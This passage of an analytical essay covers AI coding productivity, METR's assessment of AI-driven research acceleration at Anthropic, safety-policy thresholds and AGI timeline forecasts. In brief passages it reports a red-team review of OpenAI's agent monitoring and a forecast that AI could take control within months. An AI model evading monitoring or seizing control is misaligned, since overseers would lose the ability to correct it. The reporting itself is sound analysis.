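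He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Even there, the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That difference may help explain the slowdown METR found early on, because the developers it studied worked on mature projects.

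Other evidence on review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests about eight percentage points less often. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

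### From more code to the same number of downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains from AI through to the user. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, with similarly active developers a year earlier. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI coding tools, supplied some of the usage records. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

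| Output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted 180% increase in coding activity is for commits, while releases of new versions rose by 30%. Much of the extra code goes into making each change longer, not into making more changes, and people still have to decide what to build, review it and prepare the release.

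Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ is how easily that output can replace effort at the next stage. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which is very low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, for illustration, multiplying the earlier stage's output by 2.5 raises the next stage's by only 23%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by 26%. Speeding up coding beyond that 2.5-fold increase would therefore add almost nothing. A tool that sped up reviewing or releasing would help much more.

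New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months, which Demirer and colleagues measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise on any of the four platforms. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them, and the data don't show which.

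The figures for developers end in December 2025, so they miss the models of 2026. They also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without ever being downloaded. The pattern of shrinking gains will probably hold up better than the exact multiples. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar contrast with even older tools: AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

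### Profits, adoption and young workers

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, though companies that had already benefited could have gained more without changing that share. The figures are also self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

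Most American firms do not yet use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of firms. But the survey counts every firm equally, regardless of its size or whether it has only tried a chatbot or rebuilt its business around agents. The laboratories' rapidly growing revenue suggests that the firms already using AI are using much more of it.

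AI may be affecting young workers sooner. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. The cause is disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after heavy hiring during the pandemic, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm to remove the effect of firm-wide shocks, and still found a gap. This does not rule out a shock that hit junior programmers in particular. Employers might also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the gap would reflect their forecasts as well as what AI can do now.

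### Slow adoption or narrow ability

One explanation for these modest effects is that the models are nearly good enough but organisations adapt slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, partly because firms had to reorganise around them. The developers studied by He and colleagues fit this pattern, since their gains kept growing and reached a doubling only after about nine months of use. If this is right, AGI could arrive well before its effects appear in economic statistics.

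The other explanation is that the models can do less than their test scores suggest. The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for this, because slow-moving organisations can't explain the models' failures on it. Most of the work is unacceptable even though no manager has to approve a purchase or get a department to change its habits. The sixfold rise in scores over nine months means this evidence could soon be out of date, even allowing for the better tools.

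The two explanations can apply to different jobs. Slow adaptation seems the more likely explanation for programming, while design and video work still seems too hard for the models.

Holding the model fixed for some teams would help to separate the effect of better models from that of practice and reorganisation. A company could keep some teams on one model for a year and give others each new release. If output rose equally in both groups, practice and reorganisation would be responsible, whereas a rise only in the second group would suggest that the newer models were. Existing studies differ. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code gained sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and they credit better models more than practice. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with accumulated use, but it couldn't separate the effect of new models because usage was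 climbing throughout the company.

New companies offer another comparison, since they have no old procedures to change. If they released many times more working software per employee than established competitors using the same models, slow adoption would be the better explanation. Both groups would need to make similar products, because newer code is also easier for AI to work with.

Companies could also test how much human review is needed by letting a random sample of AI-written changes skip it and tracking their faults for a year. If these changes had no more faults than reviewed ones, much of the checking would be a habit that firms could drop. If they had more, the models' unreliability would make the review necessary, and faster coding would not remove the time spent on it.

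## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Faster coding may matter most at the companies that build frontier models, because each better model can do more of the work of building the next one. AI research acceleration is how many times faster capabilities improve when AI helps with the research than they would without it.

The laboratories give this signal the most weight because a large enough speed-up would shorten every later step. If an automated researcher were four years away at a laboratory's old pace, it would be two years away at double that pace, and closer still if the speed-up kept growing. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. A laboratory that spent a year at twice the old pace would also add 12 months to its lead over a rival still at the old pace.

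### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which opened its records to METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, code output and the cost of running agents, as well as benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released.

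METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. That interval covers only the statistical error in one method of analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices of analysis give anything from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

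Including unreleased models changes the estimate. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the higher figure to METR's inclusion of newer models. thezvi argues that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. The internal models released to staff since then do not fit that pattern.

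METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because the growth in Anthropic's compute did not speed up in a way that could explain the scores. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would contribute 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the AI research acceleration would be about 1.7. The 80% applies only to the autumn of 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

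Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no shortage of data, computing power or new algorithmic ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived.

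These findings surprised METR's team, which had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

A doubling on well-specified tasks does not necessarily mean a doubling in general ability. Anthropic's index measures work that a program or another model can grade, which is where models have improved most. Its benchmarks are also close to saturation.

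The choice of baseline matters just as much. If Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. METR obtained a factor of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its figures indicated, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Catching up could also be part of the explanation, since Anthropic trailed OpenAI on the public ECI for most of the baseline period.

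Before METR's report, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's jump might have come from an unusually large training run, in which case later models would fall back towards the old trend. METR's findings on compute and on the later models make that less likely. The article also suggested that Anthropic might optimise for its internal benchmarks more than for public ones. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they can't run the internal benchmarks.

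The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it says the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

### The redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment more than it considers ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

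METR's access was limited too. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

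Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position under its safety policy. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

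McCandlish's second reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help competitors speed up theirs. But Anthropic also gains from a high published figure. It was about to sell shares to the public, and Amodei's case for slowing down is stronger if AI is already accelerating research. METR's independence partly guards against both interests. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, so the company did not consistently exaggerate it in its own publications.

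No comparable outside assessment exists for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but they were there to find weaknesses in its monitoring of agents, not to measure the speed of its research. OpenAI's public scores are a rough substitute. Its best ECI score rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which almost exactly matches the old trend. Only the jump to GPT-6.2 Astra hints at an acceleration.

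### Thresholds in the safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

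Anthropic said in its November share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. METR's factor of 1.9 is just below two, and its uncertainty range extends well to either side. It concerns well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also measured from a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. But AI was already writing some code by 2025, so progress in that period may have been too fast to serve as a baseline without AI. The policy's wording supports her reading, because an expectation of doubled progress is enough and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

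Anthropic was more cautious in August, when it reported that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both judgments can be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

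METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February, finding its evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR then found such a speedup in the autumn.

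Other laboratories use different thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "high" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra has this rating. The "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A laboratory working three times as fast as before could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's "critical" level. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to progress that accelerates substantially from historical rates but doesn't give a number.

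### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

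Other measures in the same article come closer to research. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 tripled the program's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold gain. The goal and the scoring are fixed in advance, so the test covers only the part of research that comes after somebody has chosen what to optimise.

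Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. Their result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

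Anthropic also tested models' judgment using 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the test can't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, but it does suggest that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the older Opus 4.5.

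In September, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of all the company's AI research and development that Claude "led". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The rise is therefore more informative than the 26% figure itself, provided the models applied the same standard in both months.

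OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern is also based on its own measurements. The intern's tasks would take a skilled person a few days, but completing them requires less ability than leading a project, so the two companies' milestones aren't directly comparable.

An independent study found a similar division between carrying out research and judging it. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the researchers who judged the results knew the questions well and had no product to sell.

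### Why a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and a personal gain is not the same as a gain for the company.

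Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine, explains the second reason:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is the speed-up on that share. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, that half takes about 0.04 of the original total time, and the other half still takes 0.50. The whole job therefore takes about 0.54 of the original time, so the overall speed-up is about 1.85.

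| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

If AI made about half the work twelve times as fast, the company as a whole would work about 1.9 times as fast. The other half could include choosing experiments, waiting for training runs to finish and agreeing on what the results mean. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of the work AI speeds up, so the match with METR's figure shows only that the employees' claims and METR's estimate can both be true.

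The table also shows that extending AI's gains to more of the work matters more than increasing the gains where AI is already used. With half the work automated, going from a sixfold to a twelvefold gain raises the overall speed-up by only 8%. Extending the twelvefold gain from half the work to three-quarters raises it by 73%. Growth in the share of research that AI can do, which Anthropic's index tries to track, is therefore a better warning of further acceleration than employees' reports of how fast they work.

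People also tend to use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that removed most errors of a certain kind from Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. In METR's May survey, the median self-reported gain was 3x in speed but at most 2x in the value of the work.

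In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The article argues that a gain that large in this sense is very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

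Thomas Kwa of METR defends a higher estimate. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, under every standard economic model he tried. In one common model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is half of the work, output rises by a factor of 2.8, and if it is a third, by a factor of 2. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Evidence from GitHub makes this doubtful, because releases there rose far less than lines of code. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

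### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI might double the pace of research only once, by giving each researcher a fixed boost, after which progress would continue at the new rate. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to add more to research capacity than the next improvement requires.

The usual statement of the condition starts by assuming that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software does the same work with less computing power, so each doubling in efficiency also doubles the amount of research the chips can do. But the easiest ideas run out, so each doubling takes more effort than the last.

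If r equals 1, the two effects cancel. The next doubling needs twice as much research, the chips do research twice as fast, and the time per doubling stays the same. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is smaller.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reviewed past gains in software efficiency and tentatively concluded that r could well be above 1. In a related paper that year, Davidson and a colleague used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the previous one. At 3.6 it takes 39% less, and at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long. The estimates therefore allow anything from an explosive acceleration to one that soon fades. Much of the evidence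 comes from older branches of AI, such as image recognition.

The condition is harder to meet while people still do part of the research, because doubling the software's efficiency then doesn't double the research effort. If doubling efficiency raised the effort by only 20%, r would have to exceed 3.8 for progress to keep accelerating. METR's finding therefore doesn't establish that the feedback is self-sustaining, even if AI caused most of the speed-up. The condition could become easier to meet as AI takes over more of the work.

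Experiments also limit progress. Researchers learn what works by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have to wait to run their experiments. Suppose ideas and experiments counted equally and were as hard to substitute for each other as coding and later work in the study of GitHub by Demirer and colleagues. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would then speed up progress by 26%. If ideas and experiments were easier to substitute, as in the model used above for code, 12 times as much research labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

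Nobody has shown which case better describes frontier research. Anthropic writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. It uses this claim to argue that most research can be automated, but the same claim also implies that chips could become the constraint. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress in the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. The laboratories also keep buying chips, so assuming a fixed supply is too pessimistic for the next few years.

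Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, because he saw no acceleration in agents' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks. His evidence concerns a different company and a different kind of task from METR's, so he and METR could both be right. Research could be speeding up on problems with a clear score while agents improve slowly on the rest. In that case, the parts of research that AI does badly would increasingly limit the overall speed of research, as Amdahl's law predicts.

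Cotra takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. In that case, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Another year of data would help show whether it does compound, because self-sustaining feedback would make Anthropic's scores curve upward, whereas a fixed boost from AI would make them rise along a steeper straight line.

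## Turning the evidence into dates

The acceleration at Anthropic would bring every later milestone much closer if it sustains itself, but only somewhat closer if it is a one-off gain. The simplest forecasts leave out this feedback. They extend a trend in AI ability and calculate when it will reach a level that would matter.

### A working month and a working year

METR's time horizon suits this method because it expresses ability in human working time. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month has about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The wait is

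waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 to 2,000 takes 7. The dates below count from mid-March 2026.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate for the period since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Several later estimates | May 2027 | July 2028 |
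| 207 days | Roughly the average since 2019 | February 2028 | February 2030 |

The date depends most on the doubling time. The fastest and slowest rates give dates 13 months apart for the month-long task and 27 months apart for the year-long one. The measured rate depends partly on which models are included in the fit, so Epoch AI repeats its trend estimates using only record-setting models, and then using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

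These dates also depend on other assumptions. At four months per doubling, a true starting horizon of 32 hours would make every date four months earlier. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would make them about ten months later, if the two horizons are as far apart as they were for GPT-5. The largest adjustment is for real work, because Naam estimated that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks was 33 times shorter than on benchmarks. If that factor also applies to the 50% horizon, it adds five doublings, and AI would reach a horizon of one working year on real tasks in March 2030 instead of July 2028.

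All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If it starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year in December 2027. It then passes every finite length by July 2029, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches a working year in May 2029. These two patterns can be hard to tell apart from seven past doublings.

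*METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's January figures, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. It estimates the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and links the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Laboratories could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it makes up a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

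A model with a time horizon of a working month or year would not necessarily be AGI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that in March 2026 publicly available models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. In one example, Claude wrote a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) almost entirely by itself. By that estimate, models had reached a working month on those tasks ten months before the earliest date in the table, but software companies still needed programmers.

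A person in the second half of a year-long job draws on what they learned in the first half, but current models store little of what they experience. Some work has no measurable horizon. METR's November update found, for example, that models never succeeded at designing AI evaluations. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon marks the arrival of even an automated coder, which needs much less breadth than AGI.

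### Adding research feedback

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasting model works in a loop:

1. The computing power used for training and the efficiency of the software together determine how capable AI is.
2. More capable AI adds coding labour and improves "research taste", the ability to choose experiments that pay off.
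3. Coding, taste and the chips available for experiments determine how fast the software improves.
4. More efficient software makes the next AI more capable.

Since August 2026, the model has also required a laboratory to train a new AI before any software improvement takes effect, which makes very sudden acceleration less likely.

The forecasters still have to decide how capable an automated coder must be. Their preferred guide is coding uplift, the number of times faster programmers work with AI. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

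months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is November 2027.

The group also extrapolates time horizons and the leading laboratory's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game, though it also depends on prices and on how many chips a laboratory reserves for customers. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all of them and concede that they may have leaned towards answers they already believed.

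The forecasters don't fully trust the model either. Brendan Halstead's model output was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for errors nobody had thought of. Eli Lifland also chose a later forecast than the model's. He had done the same before *AI 2027*, when an earlier model's estimate for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was December 2028 and his own median was 2030.

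The date in *AI 2027* was therefore never one that all its authors considered most likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In August the authors graded the scenario and found that events were moving at 70–90% of its speed. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They judged that they had been right about coding automation in early 2026 and about a Chinese lag of roughly six months. But the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the public paid less attention to AI than they had expected.

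### The revisions of November

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed these forecasts within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution to the speed-up at a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%.

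The new forecasts concern two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good at research that a laboratory would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating" AI, which beats the best people at virtually every mental task and could automate all white-collar work. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. All the group's forecasters now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

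They tried several methods for dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 by now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gains staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small fraction of runs that happened to match METR's estimate, which was very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warn that they published in a hurry. When they kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

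They estimate that AI's effect on research is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August this measure lagged well behind the others. Most of that reversal probably comes from better information about Anthropic, not from a change there in three months. The measure is too sensitive to a single report to support precise dates.

A speed-up of 1.7 has such a large effect because it implies a much larger gain in researchers' output. Cotra works through the case where the overall pace of progress doubles. Capability grows with both training compute and software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty. Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. If the two count equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is four- to ninefold. Discoveries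 also get harder as the easy ones run out, so she estimates a gain of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. A small change in the assumed weight of experiments would alter that estimate considerably.

Other researchers moved in the same direction. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, now sees strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the group that METR grew out of, thinks AI could take control within six to 12 months. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%,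 and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

These revisions are not independent, because nearly all of them follow from the same METR report on one company, and most of the report's evidence is secret. If METR is wrong, every revision that relied on its report is wrong too.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that others treated as one. He accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he thinks that whether progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence "could still go either way". Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so extra research labour clearly helps. However, a shortage of chips for experiments could cap progress at several times today's pace, and METR's findings don't test that possibility. The AI Futures Project's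 forecasts for 2027 are bolder than his partly because they depend on both conclusions.

### What the surveys ask

Broader groups of forecasters give dates from 2028 to 2116, but they answer very different questions. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus is when the first "weakly general AI system" will be devised, tested, and publicly announced. Another leaves out "weakly" and sets harder tests. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then for the year if it does. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, using two wordings of its question. In both, it told respondents to consider what machines could do, not what employers would adopt.

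| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, a common-sense test and school mathematics, and learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, exam questions and programming problems, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
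| AI Impacts, all tasks (2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations (2023) | Machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts dates, one for tasks and one for occupations, are 69 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The wording alone therefore makes a huge difference, and neither date is a settled belief. On Metaculus, the harder tests make the forecast date about four years later. Those tests include a robot, so a purely digital system that could do any office job would not qualify.

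The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on other forecasting questions. Under the same assumption, their median year was 2047.

Definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it has a fair chance of arriving before 2028. Part of the gap exists because the experts answered six months before METR's report, and part because Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. The rest, probably more than a decade, is disagreement about how fast AI will learn to do the work it now does badly.

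### What the leaders predicted

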